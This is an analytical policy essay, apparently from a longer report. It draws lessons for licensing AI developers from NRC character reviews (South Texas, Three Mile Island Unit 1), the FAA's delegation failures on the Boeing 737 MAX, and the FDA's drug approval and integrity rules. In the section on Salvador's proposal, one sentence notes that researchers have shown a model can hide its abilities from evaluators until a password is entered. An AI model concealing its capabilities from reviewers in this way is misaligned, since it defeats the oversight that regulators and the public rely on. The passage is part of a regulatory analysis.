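Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act (*License applications* in the U.S. Code) lets the NRC require whatever information it needs to judge an applicant's "technical and financial qualifications" and "character". Congress did not define character, and the NRC had not settled on a definition by the early 1980s. NRC licensing boards have three judges, usually including two technical specialists, and one of these boards had to work out a definition for a dispute over the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant. Its ruling is in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984).

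The board divided competence into three questions: whether the company's staff and managers have enough expertise and experience to build the plant properly and run it safely, whether the organisation lets them use that expertise, and whether its written procedures require them to. An examiner can answer much of this from staffing records, organisation charts and manuals.

The board took character to include how likely the company was to use its competence to meet the safety rules. It looked mainly at the company's truthfulness, its reaction when inspectors found violations, and whether it took responsibility for the plant and tried to stay informed about it. The board wrote that even the most technically qualified applicant should be denied a licence if its character was deficient, and that good character could not make up for incompetence.

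Truthfulness matters so much because the NRC cannot watch everything. It relies on companies for accurate information and mostly reviews and audits their work. A false statement can break the law even if the company believed it, but the board counted it against the company's character only if the company knew it was false or intended it to be.

A company can also face the test when it takes over an existing plant. In a case about the Georgia Power Company, a licensing board ruled that a reactor's licence may pass only to a company with the necessary character and competence (NRC, 1993). An AI developer licence would need a similar rule, because otherwise an unfit company could get a licence by buying a licensed company.

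Britain puts more emphasis on whether the organisation can keep doing the work. An applicant for a nuclear site licence must show the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) which posts it needs for safety and how it will fill them with qualified people. The licence is not transferable. One of its standard conditions requires the company to maintain adequate staff and money, and to assess any reorganisation that could affect safety before carrying it out. ONR can order the company to halt such a reorganisation. Tern, the careless AI firm in the invented example, left its top safety post empty for months. Under a British-style licence, it would have had to explain to the regulator how it was covering the gap.

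### The South Texas Project

Houston Lighting and Power was building the South Texas plant through a contractor, Brown & Root, and neither had much nuclear experience. In April 1980 NRC inspectors reported 22 violations and serious weaknesses in the company's quality control. The company accepted almost all the findings and paid a $100,000 penalty. The commissioners noted at least 12 investigations in two and a half years, evidence that people had harassed and threatened quality inspectors, and apparently false statements in the company's safety report. They told the licensing board to consider whether to deny the company an operating licence on these grounds.

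Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, a local group, argued that the board should judge the company by its past, because a company could become competent by hiring people but its character changed much less easily and perhaps not at all. The board disagreed, saying that new managers, education and experience could change a company's character, and that its own job was to predict future conduct rather than to punish. It accepted that some defects might be impossible to correct without a radical change of control, and gave intentional dishonesty condoned by management as a possible example.

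The supposedly false statements described how workers would lay and test the soil packed around the foundations. Most were accurate when the company wrote them, but the work later differed from what they described. The rest were already wrong, but the company did not know it. H. Shannon Phillips, the NRC inspector stationed at the site from 1979 to 1982, called the company "probably the most open licensee that I've ever dealt with".

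In March 1984 the board blamed the violations on inexperience rather than bad character. It found the company's earlier competence questionable but credited it for replacing Brown & Root with two more experienced firms, Bechtel and Ebasco. NRC staff called the replacement the most extreme corrective action possible, although the company had not made it specifically to improve quality control.

An AI licensing office could easily meet a similar applicant, one that is candid but not yet competent. In South Texas, the company's candour let the regulator see its incompetence and push it to improve. But the evidence of that candour is weaker because the opponents called no witnesses, so all the testimony came from the company's witnesses and the NRC staff. An inspector who has spent years on a site knows the company better than any visitor, but may also have come to like the people there.

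The finding was provisional too. NRC appeal judges later pointed out that the board still had to hear evidence about a study of Brown & Root's engineering, which Houston had commissioned from a consultant, Quadrex. It was still unclear whether Houston had passed the study on promptly. Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power's *Motion for Reconsideration* quotes the appeal board as saying in February 1985 that it could not yet rule on Houston's fitness. Both reactors eventually received licences and began operating in the late 1980s.

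### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On 28 March 1979, part of the fuel in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Unit 1, next door, was undamaged and had been closed for refuelling, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to stay closed. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the NRC doubted whether the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), could run a reactor, and was not concerned about the structure. The restart took more than six years to settle. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which ended the shutdown, records over 155 days of hearings with 13 parties.

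In August 1981 a licensing board approved the company's management, subject to ten conditions. NRC staff had just reported that two senior operators might have cheated in their licensing exams, so the board left that matter open. It held further hearings and approved the company again in July 1982. This time it required outside auditors to examine the training programme during a two-year probation, and managers to check exam answers routinely for signs of copying.

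More serious evidence followed. Harold Hartman, a former operator at Unit 2, alleged that staff there had manipulated leak tests before the accident to hide leak rates above the allowed limits. Federal prosecutors charged Metropolitan Edison, the GPU subsidiary that had run the plant, and in 1984 it pleaded guilty to one count and did not contest six others. Documents from the trial in GPU's lawsuit against the reactor's manufacturer also raised new questions about GPU's managers.

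In July 1984 the NRC's staff concluded that if they had known during the original hearings about Metropolitan Edison's pattern of conduct, they would probably have found that the company failed the standard. Experts had spent years examining the company and missed much of this conduct. The evidence came largely from a former employee, a criminal case and a commercial lawsuit. An AI regulator would probably also need protected whistleblowers and a way to use evidence from the courts.

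The staff still recommended GPU Nuclear, the new subsidiary that now ran Unit 1, and the commissioners agreed on 29 May 1985. They asked whether there was "reasonable assurance" that the company had enough character to operate the plant safely and follow the rules. They also said that a company's actions, including its efforts to correct problems, should generally be judged as a pattern rather than one at a time.

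Much of their reasoning was about who now worked there. Eight of the twelve senior managers had joined GPU after the accident, as had 235 of the 435 people in key jobs. About 915 employees worked on Unit 1, up from about 315, and the training staff had grown from 7 to 55. GPU Nuclear had replaced its president and added three outside directors, who ran a safety committee with its own staff. As a condition of the restart, nobody who had operated Unit 2 before the accident could hold a responsible job at Unit 1 without the NRC's approval. The few exceptions included the operations manager, Michael Ross, whom investigators had cleared.

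The decision also described failings at the new company, which had in some cases been slow to admit the cheating and discipline those responsible, and had broken procedures during the clean-up of Unit 2. The commissioners held it responsible for the harassment of Richard Parks, a contractor's employee who had complained about the safety of the clean-up. But they found no persuasive evidence that anyone then in charge had taken part in wrongdoing.

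*Shocking Disregard*, by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group that took part in the hearings, quotes legislators' criticism that the majority did not know the main issues and relied totally on its staff. The group also says that local people had voted overwhelmingly against the restart in a non-binding referendum. The criticism about staff is hard to assess from the decision itself, which discusses the evidence at length but takes most of its facts from staff and investigators. Two questions about management had still not gone through every stage of review. One was about training, and the other was about a misleading telegram that GPU's president was accused of sending to a congressman.

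The commissioners argued that they could not wait. A company normally gets a hearing before it is shut down. An emergency order skips that step, so the law requires the regulator to lift the order once the original concerns have been resolved. The Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic without a prior hearing. Those controls ended far sooner than the shutdown, but with no published explanation of what had changed.

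In both cases, the company had to replace people, accept outside scrutiny and wait because of its poor record. The character test forced changes more than it kept companies out. Its weakness is that a company can change its name and managers faster than the way it operates. The commissioners tried to address this by examining training, procedures and the board as well as personnel, and by requiring the NRC's agreement to reverse some of the changes.

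### Where the examiners came from

The American government could examine reactors because it had developed much of the technology itself. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had issued basic regulations for the new industry and three construction permits for power reactors, and had signed its first contract under a programme to design and build a power reactor with a private partner. Its regulators could ask colleagues who had built reactors. But the commission also promoted the industry it regulated, and Congress split it in two in the mid-1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulatory staff and still pays the national laboratories for research and independent calculations.

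Before the 2025 departures, the NRC had a little under 3,000 staff and a budget of more than $900 million a year. Companies pay for most of this through annual charges on operating plants and fees of roughly $300 for each hour of review. In 2024, Congress decided to cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by about half. At the full rate, the $10 million Congress gives CAISI each year would pay for about 33,000 hours of review, or the work of about 20 reviewers.

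Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, ranked American agencies to find useful comparisons for AI. The NRC ranked at the 88th percentile for expertise, measured by the share of employees with doctorates, but only at the 48th for large fines against major companies. The ranking for fines may be a poor measure of its toughness. A regulator that can keep a plant closed needs fines less, and six idle years must have cost GPU far more than the $100,000 Houston paid.

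Reviewing a new design is slow even with this staff. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016. NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the agency formally certified the design in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its application. It then raised the reactor's power and had to apply again. The second review took less than two years, partly because the reviewers already knew the design.

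The NRC can also reject an application without proving that the reactor is dangerous. In January 2022 it refused one from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which of the reactor's systems mattered for safety. Oklo was free to apply again. An AI office could likewise refuse a developer whose safety evidence has gaps, without having to find the danger itself, but it would still need reviewers who knew what a complete application should contain.

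### The industry's own inspectors

The commissioners gave GPU Nuclear credit for seeking the views of outside evaluators, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear companies founded INPO in December 1979 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, interviews them and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade.

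INPO has no legal power, but operators have strong reasons to accept its judgement. At private meetings, chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. In early 1988, after the NRC had closed the Peach Bottom plant because staff were sleeping on duty, INPO sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left. Operators also know that an accident at one company can hurt them all. In 1985, the Christian Science Monitor quoted a remark that Three Mile Island had been "a drag on the industry from the start".

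AI companies might be able to copy some of this, and engineers from a rival laboratory would probably spot weak practices faster than a civil servant would. But most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost nothing by sharing their practices with each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, and they have no common insurer whose premiums depend on a grade. INPO also works alongside a regulator that can close a plant, so an operator that ignores INPO's advice risks intervention by that regulator.

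### Faster reviews and fewer staff

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to overhaul the NRC. It required the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on extensions for existing ones within 12. The agency also had to limit its review fees, rewrite its regulations and reorganise, with staff cuts. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended. That summer the press reported that nearly 200 people had left the agency since January and that many senior posts had only acting heads.

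The reviews have not slowed so far. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's proposed reactor in Wyoming, about 18 months after they began and well ahead of the original schedule, and the commissioners approved construction in early 2026. This is some evidence that the old pace was slower than necessary. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the review, because a missed flaw may not show up for years and the people who did most of the work had joined before the cuts. The NRC must also judge whether closed plants are ready to run again. Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019, is preparing for another restart under a new name. The NRC's *Crane Clean Energy Center/Three Mile Island Unit 1 Restart Inspection Plan* calls for inspectors to give the agency an "objective and documented basis" for its decision.

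A fixed term might give CAISI's director some protection, but Hanson had one and it did not keep him in his job.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactor physics was well understood by the time of these disputes, so regulators could often rule out a danger. In 1984 a campaigner objected to a plan to store fresh fuel outdoors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, fearing that a tornado, an explosion or a dropped container could start a nuclear reaction. The NRC appeal board replied that a sustained reaction needs enough uranium, a material such as water to slow the neutrons, a precise arrangement of the fuel rods and careful control of the heat. None of the feared accidents could create all these conditions, so the board dismissed the objection without asking for a test. AISI cannot rule out dangers in an AI model this way, because it has no theory for working out which abilities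 a model must lack. Nuclear regulators have had surprises too, including the accident at Unit 2, but they could work out afterwards what had happened and check other reactors for the same fault.

Reactors also change slowly. The commissioners could spend six years on Three Mile Island because the reactor was still the same machine at the end. During such an inquiry, an AI developer would replace its models many times, and probably many of its staff. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites the NRC's separate permits for building and operating a reactor as a template for regulating AI, but warns that normal administrative procedure may be too slow for such a fast-moving technology. Delay would matter less when judging a company than when judging one model, because a company's habit of hiding bad results can last through several generations of products.

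The largest difference is who had the knowledge. In the 1950s a company that wanted to build a reactor had to learn much of the technology from the government, which also decided whether to give it a permit. With frontier AI the government has to learn from the companies, by hiring their former staff and asking for access to their models. This dependence matters less for the character test than for the rest of a licence. The evidence at Three Mile Island included exam papers, personnel changes and a criminal conviction, most of which a good investigator can follow without a physics degree. But someone still had to understand the purpose of a leak test before a false one could count against the company.

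## Certifying aircraft and airlines

A new American airline needs approval from two government offices, one that judges whether the company is fit to run an airline and one that judges whether it can fly safely. The manufacturer of its aircraft needs separate approvals for the design and the factory. Many proposals for AI merge these judgements into one licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also long let manufacturers' own employees do much of its checking, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

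### The fitness of a new airline

The U.S. Department of Transportation decides whether a company is "fit, willing, and able" to be an airline. Its guide for applicants, *Information Packet on How to Become a Certificated Air Carrier* (2012), sets out a test of the company's managerial competence, finances and willingness to comply with regulations. The department's current web page, *U.S. Air Carriers*, describes the same test.

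Analysts judge competence by reading an organisation chart and the résumé of every key manager. Each résumé must account for any period of unemployment. The financial rule is mostly arithmetic. An airline must have enough money to cover all its costs before the first flight plus three months of normal operations, without counting any revenue. If it expects to spend $5 million before it starts flying and $80 million in its first year of operations, it needs $25 million. A bank or other outside party must confirm that the airline has the money.

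Analysts at the US Department of Transportation judge whether a new airline is likely to follow the rules partly by looking at the past conduct of the people behind it. The applicant must list pending enforcement actions against its owners, managers and related companies, any charges of fraud, felony or antitrust violations in the past ten years, and recent accidents. The department warns in its guide for applicants that hiding such a matter is usually "far more damaging than the matter being disclosed", because it may dismiss or deny a misleading application. Whoever signs the application can be imprisoned for up to five years for deliberately lying in it. An AI licensing office could require most of the same disclosures.

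These checks require little knowledge of aircraft. The department asks the FAA whether it has found any problems, and the FAA separately examines the airline's operations, maintenance and training. The application goes into a public file, and anyone with an interest has 21 days to support or oppose it. If the facts are disputed, a judge may hold a hearing. A complete application takes at least four months. Most new airlines begin under restrictions, such as a maximum number of aircraft, and must tell the department about any major change of owners or managers.

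In December 2006 the US Department of Transportation tentatively rejected Virgin America, a start-up airline, because it thought Richard Branson's British Virgin Group would really control the company. American law requires US citizens to control US airlines. Virgin America rearranged its ownership, agreed to replace its chief executive and won approval in May 2007. The citizenship test limits foreigners to 25% of the voting stock, but officials must also judge whether loans, contracts or the power to appoint directors give foreigners control. The case shows that officials will look beyond an applicant's paperwork, but it is little evidence of how well they detect dishonest managers.

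### The design and the factory

The FAA approves an aircraft's design, including all its parts, with a type certificate. A production certificate then allows a factory to make copies of the approved design, as Mark and Scher explain. The factory needs its own approval because workers can assemble a good design badly. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly. An AI model is much easier to copy because every copy of the file is the same. A production certificate for AI would therefore mostly concern the security of the data centres that hold the model.

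Type certification starts with a list of requirements called the certification basis. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to adapt the system to AI, gives examples of how specific they are. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. During take-off, a two-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet must still have enough power to climb at a gradient of 1.2%. Unusual designs get extra requirements called "special conditions", and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32 of them.

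### How company employees act for the FAA

Once the FAA and the manufacturer agree on the requirements and how to test for each one, the FAA decides which findings to make itself. It leaves the others to a unit of company employees who hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). For example, one Boeing engineer might design a part and another test it. A member of the unit then reads the test report and signs a finding, on the FAA's behalf, that the part meets the requirement.

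Congress has let the FAA delegate certification work in some form for decades. Before Boeing's unit began work in 2009, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the company, who dealt with the agency directly. Under the new system, Boeing chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. Like auditors paid by the firm they audit, they worked for a company with an interest in their findings.

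The FAA approves the procedures of a manufacturer's certification unit, audits its work and reads a sample of its documents. It can take back any finding or suspend the unit's authority. During the 737 MAX programme, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people, so they could examine only a small part of its work.

The agency says it could not replace these employees. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The additional staff would be about seven times the size of the FAA's aircraft certification service, which Salvador puts at just over 1,400 people. Elwell was defending the system two weeks after the MAX's grounding, so his estimate may be high. But even half that many people would be very hard to recruit, and those who know a new aircraft best would still work for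 its manufacturer.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 to have the MAX certified as a new version of the 737, a design from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. This software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

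Boeing first designed MCAS for a tight, high-speed turn that airline pilots almost never make. The software acted only if it detected both a high nose angle and the strong force that such a turn produces, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the nose also tended to rise. A slow aircraft does not produce that force, so Boeing dropped the force requirement. This meant that one faulty sensor could trigger the software. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so Boeing let MCAS move it by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again.

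Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing sent to the FAA still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 had asked the FAA in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

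The FAA certified the first MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and the MCAS software repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved by itself. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

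*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser among the safety issues. All of these are fairly easy to understand from an accurate description of the software. The FAA had engineers who could have recognised the danger, but those who most needed such a description did not have it.

### What investigators blamed

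The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification of the 737 MAX's flight control system. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led the team. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains the team's findings, along with recommendations from individual members, who did not have to agree with each other.

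*FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the finding that Boeing's documents never evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". An FAA engineer could therefore read one document and miss how the pieces worked together. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the agency's inadequate awareness of the software and limited involvement kept it from properly assessing what Boeing proposed. The review panel also reported signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who were making findings for the FAA. According to DW, the panel concluded that the agency lacked manpower and expertise.

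The rules were partly at fault. Regulators let a manufacturer update an approved design without re-examining the parts that the changes do not affect, and some of the requirements for the MAX dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately address how several changes combine or how pilots respond to them. Hart wrote in his covering letter that as systems become more complex, the rules are less likely to cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe.

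AVweb's *Review Panel* summarises the review as finding that the FAA delegated too much to Boeing. In his letter, Hart took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general, but recommended examining whether the procedures had become so bureaucratic that they stifled communication. More paperwork could therefore make the problem worse if engineers at Boeing and the FAA exchange forms instead of talking.

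The Democratic majority of the House transportation committee was harsher about Boeing in its own investigation, published in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, although at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about the test result. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

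The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled engineers who had the necessary knowledge. Several specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's position that the change was impractical. Hiring more experts would not have helped in that case. The main failure with MCAS was that Boeing did not share important information, and the FAA had too few people looking closely enough to discover it.

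### Reform, the door plug and Boeing's powers since

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who makes findings on its behalf, and the law protects those employees from interference by their managers. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. These rules address the MAX's failures fairly directly, but they still depend on someone recognising which features are critical.

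On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Boeing factory workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without replacing four bolts, and nobody had made the required record of the work. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's inspections. The approved design was sound, so a stricter review before the FAA issued the type certificate would not have prevented the accident.

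The FAA has returned some authority to Boeing since then. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, but from late September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, with FAA inspectors and Boeing employees issuing them in alternate weeks. Earlier that month it had proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. The FAA alleged that in one of these, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX that the member had judged did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The member's judgement was evidently sound, but by the FAA's account the member still faced pressure to approve the aircraft after the reform.

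### The case for delegation

Flying became far safer during the decades when manufacturers did much of the checking. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Salvador counts two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, a period with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident raised questions mainly about air traffic control and helicopter routes.

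This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation helped, because engines, pilot training, collision warnings and accident investigation all improved over the same period. The American figures also leave out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia on an aircraft model the FAA had certified. A regulator's record should include failures abroad of the products it certified. The same would apply to AI models, since companies sell them worldwide.

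Delegation probably works best for familiar questions. An FAA engineer who has seen hundreds of tests of emergency lights can leave the next one to Boeing and notice if the result looks odd. But the agency doesn't yet understand a new kind of software when it decides whether to examine it closely, so it relies largely on the company's own description. If that description makes a dangerous feature sound minor, the FAA may delegate a finding it should have made itself. This problem would arise much more often with frontier AI, because many of a new model's abilities are unfamiliar.

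### A type certificate for AI models

Salvador proposes a model approval process that would begin before training. A company planning to use more than 10^26 operations would apply to a new federal agency for permission to train. The company would describe the model, its training data and its security, and forecast the model's performance at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts would review the application. During training, the company would test saved copies of the model against its forecasts, and the board could order a pause if the model's abilities grew much faster than expected.

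During training, the agency would write the certification basis with help from the company, and the company would plan an experiment for each requirement. Once the model was finished, the company would run the experiments and use the results to argue that the model met every requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the experiments, perhaps without telling the company which ones. If the model passed, the agency would specify how the company could release it and what safeguards had to stay in place.

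Harrow, the careful AI firm in the invented example, would have to forecast its model's skill at chemistry before training. If a half-trained copy could guide a student through making a nerve agent, the board would probably stop the training run. Testing during training would catch the danger months earlier than a test before release, but only if someone had thought to include dangerous chemistry in the tests.

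Salvador regards writing the certification basis as perhaps the most threatening challenge for the whole scheme. An aviation regulator can imagine both pilots falling ill and require a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. Frontier AI has only a few years of history from which regulators can identify such cases. Officials may assume that future accidents will resemble past ones, and features that are harmless alone may be dangerous in combination.

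Writing the list of experiments demands the most expertise, because it means deciding which dangers matter, which experiments would reveal them, and whether the list is complete enough to justify a release. Running an experiment that someone has already specified is also difficult, but AISI does comparable work now. The FAA had thousands of detailed requirements and many decades of accidents to learn from, and it still approved MCAS. Salvador suggests that early requirements for AI could state broad principles until the agency knows more. That would avoid false precision, but each decision would depend even more on the skill of whoever applied the principles.

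Salvador is fairly hopeful about staffing, although only about 5% of Americans with doctorates in AI work in government. Few models would be under review at once, academics could help, and the agency could leave much of the work to applicants, so only its senior supervisors would need rare technical skills. The MAX is a strong reason not to rely on applicants in this way. Supervisors need people who understand the details well enough to notice that something is missing, and those people learn partly by running tests themselves. A company might also show the agency a model that hides its abilities until someone enters a password, which researchers have already demonstrated.

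He also argues that AI companies would have more reason than Boeing to be honest. A manufacturer can sell one design for decades, whereas an AI developer needs approval for a new model every year or two, and an agency it had misled could greatly delay the next one. This incentive is real, but frequent approvals also mean frequent deadlines. Boeing rushed the MAX because Airbus was already selling a more efficient competitor, and AI developers face that kind of pressure with almost every release.

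## Approving medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The company pays for and runs nearly all the experiments, but the FDA's own staff check the results and make the decision. The FAA, by contrast, leaves many findings to Boeing's employees. People who want AI models to require government approval often cite the FDA as a template.

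### From thalidomide to proof that a drug works

A 1906 law let American officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market only after they went on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But a manufacturer's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

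In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking the company for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. In November 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world but very few in the United States.

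Kelsey held up the thalidomide application without having discovered that the drug caused birth defects. She had recognised that the company's evidence was inadequate, and the law let her delay approval for that reason alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later rejected Oklo's reactor application on similar grounds.

The case also exposed a gap in the law, which had let Richardson-Merrell give thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, with almost no supervision. In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over trials on people, and required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The evidence requirement lets the FDA weigh a drug's risks against a measured benefit, though it would not have stopped thalidomide, which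 did help people sleep.

The FDA did not have enough experts to apply the new standard to all the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. It turned to the National Academy of Sciences, whose panels of outside specialists reviewed more than 3,000 products. The agency eventually found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that its use of phased trials owed much to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute.

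### What reviewers do with an application

A company first tests a new drug on animals and then sends the FDA its plan for testing it on people. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the company can begin a Phase I trial, in which it usually gives the drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to see how toxic it is. Phase II may involve several hundred patients. Phase III often involves thousands, and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Because the trials start small and the FDA can halt them at any stage, relatively few people are at risk while the drug is least understood.

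The company then submits a huge file of results to the FDA, where a team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews it. The file includes data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can rerun the company's analysis and try others. In 2000 a medical journal published a large trial in which the painkiller Celebrex seemed to cause fewer serious stomach problems than older drugs. The article covered only the first six months of the trial. FDA reviewers had the full results, which showed no clear advantage in serious ulcers, and the agency kept the usual ulcer warning on the label. An AI office that saw only a developer's summary of its tests could easily be misled in the same way as the journal's readers.

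FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran a trial and compare patients' records with the data in the application. Other inspectors check the factory. While the agency was reviewing the antibiotic Ketek, its inspectors found serious problems at the clinic of an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 people in a safety study and who later went to prison for fraud. But in January 2003 FDA managers presented the study to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the problems. The agency approved Ketek in 2004, saying that it had relied on other evidence. Reports of liver failure followed, and in 2007 the FDA removed two of the drug's three approved uses.

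Advisory committees meet in public and vote on difficult applications, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice. According to BioSpace's *Deep dive* (2026), the agency went against them three times out of seven in 2025, a much higher rate than in the previous five years, though seven cases are too few to establish a trend. Because the votes are public, outsiders can see when officials have overruled the experts, which they could not do with CAISI's findings on Mythos.

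Many applications do not succeed at the first attempt. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications filed in fiscal year 2024 and 68% of the rest, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress*.

### Companies that lied

In 1984 Congress made it easier to sell generic drugs. A manufacturer no longer had to repeat the original trials if it could show that the body absorbed its copy the same way as the brand-name drug. The first company to win approval could take much of the market. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, suspected that FDA reviewers were holding back its applications to help its rivals. It hired private detectives, who found evidence in a reviewer's household rubbish, and in 1988 it took its suspicions to a House subcommittee.

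Several FDA employees later pleaded guilty to taking illegal payments from companies. Investigators also found that some manufacturers had falsified their data. Two of these manufacturers, Vitarine and Bolar, had passed tests by using the brand-name drug in place of their own copies. The FDA had plenty of staff who could interpret the test results, but they could not tell from the results that the capsules came from another company. As at Three Mile Island, much of the evidence came from outside the regulator.

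The FDA responded in 1991 with an integrity policy that covers a company's conduct as well as its products. If the agency finds a pattern of false statements or bribery that casts doubt on a company's data, it can stop reviewing the company's pending applications. To restart reviews, the company normally has to identify those responsible, remove them from authority over such work, bring in outside auditors and give the FDA a plan for correcting the problems.

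Congress passed a debarment law in 1992. Under it, anyone with a federal felony conviction for conduct connected with a drug's approval can never again work, in any capacity, for a company that has an approved drug or is applying for one. A convicted company can lose the right to seek generic drug approvals for one to ten years. Every applicant must certify that it did not use the services of a debarred person.

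Debarment comes late, but it requires almost no judgement from the FDA because a court has already reached the verdict. The integrity policy can work faster if someone detects the dishonesty. In 2009 the FDA applied it to an Indian factory owned by Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs, over falsified data. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had alerted the agency in 2005. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million.

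An AI office could use both tools without first working out a general theory of corporate character. Debarring individuals would also address a weakness in the NRC's approach, because executives who had hidden test results could not start again at another developer.

### Paying for reviewers, and the deadlines that came with the money

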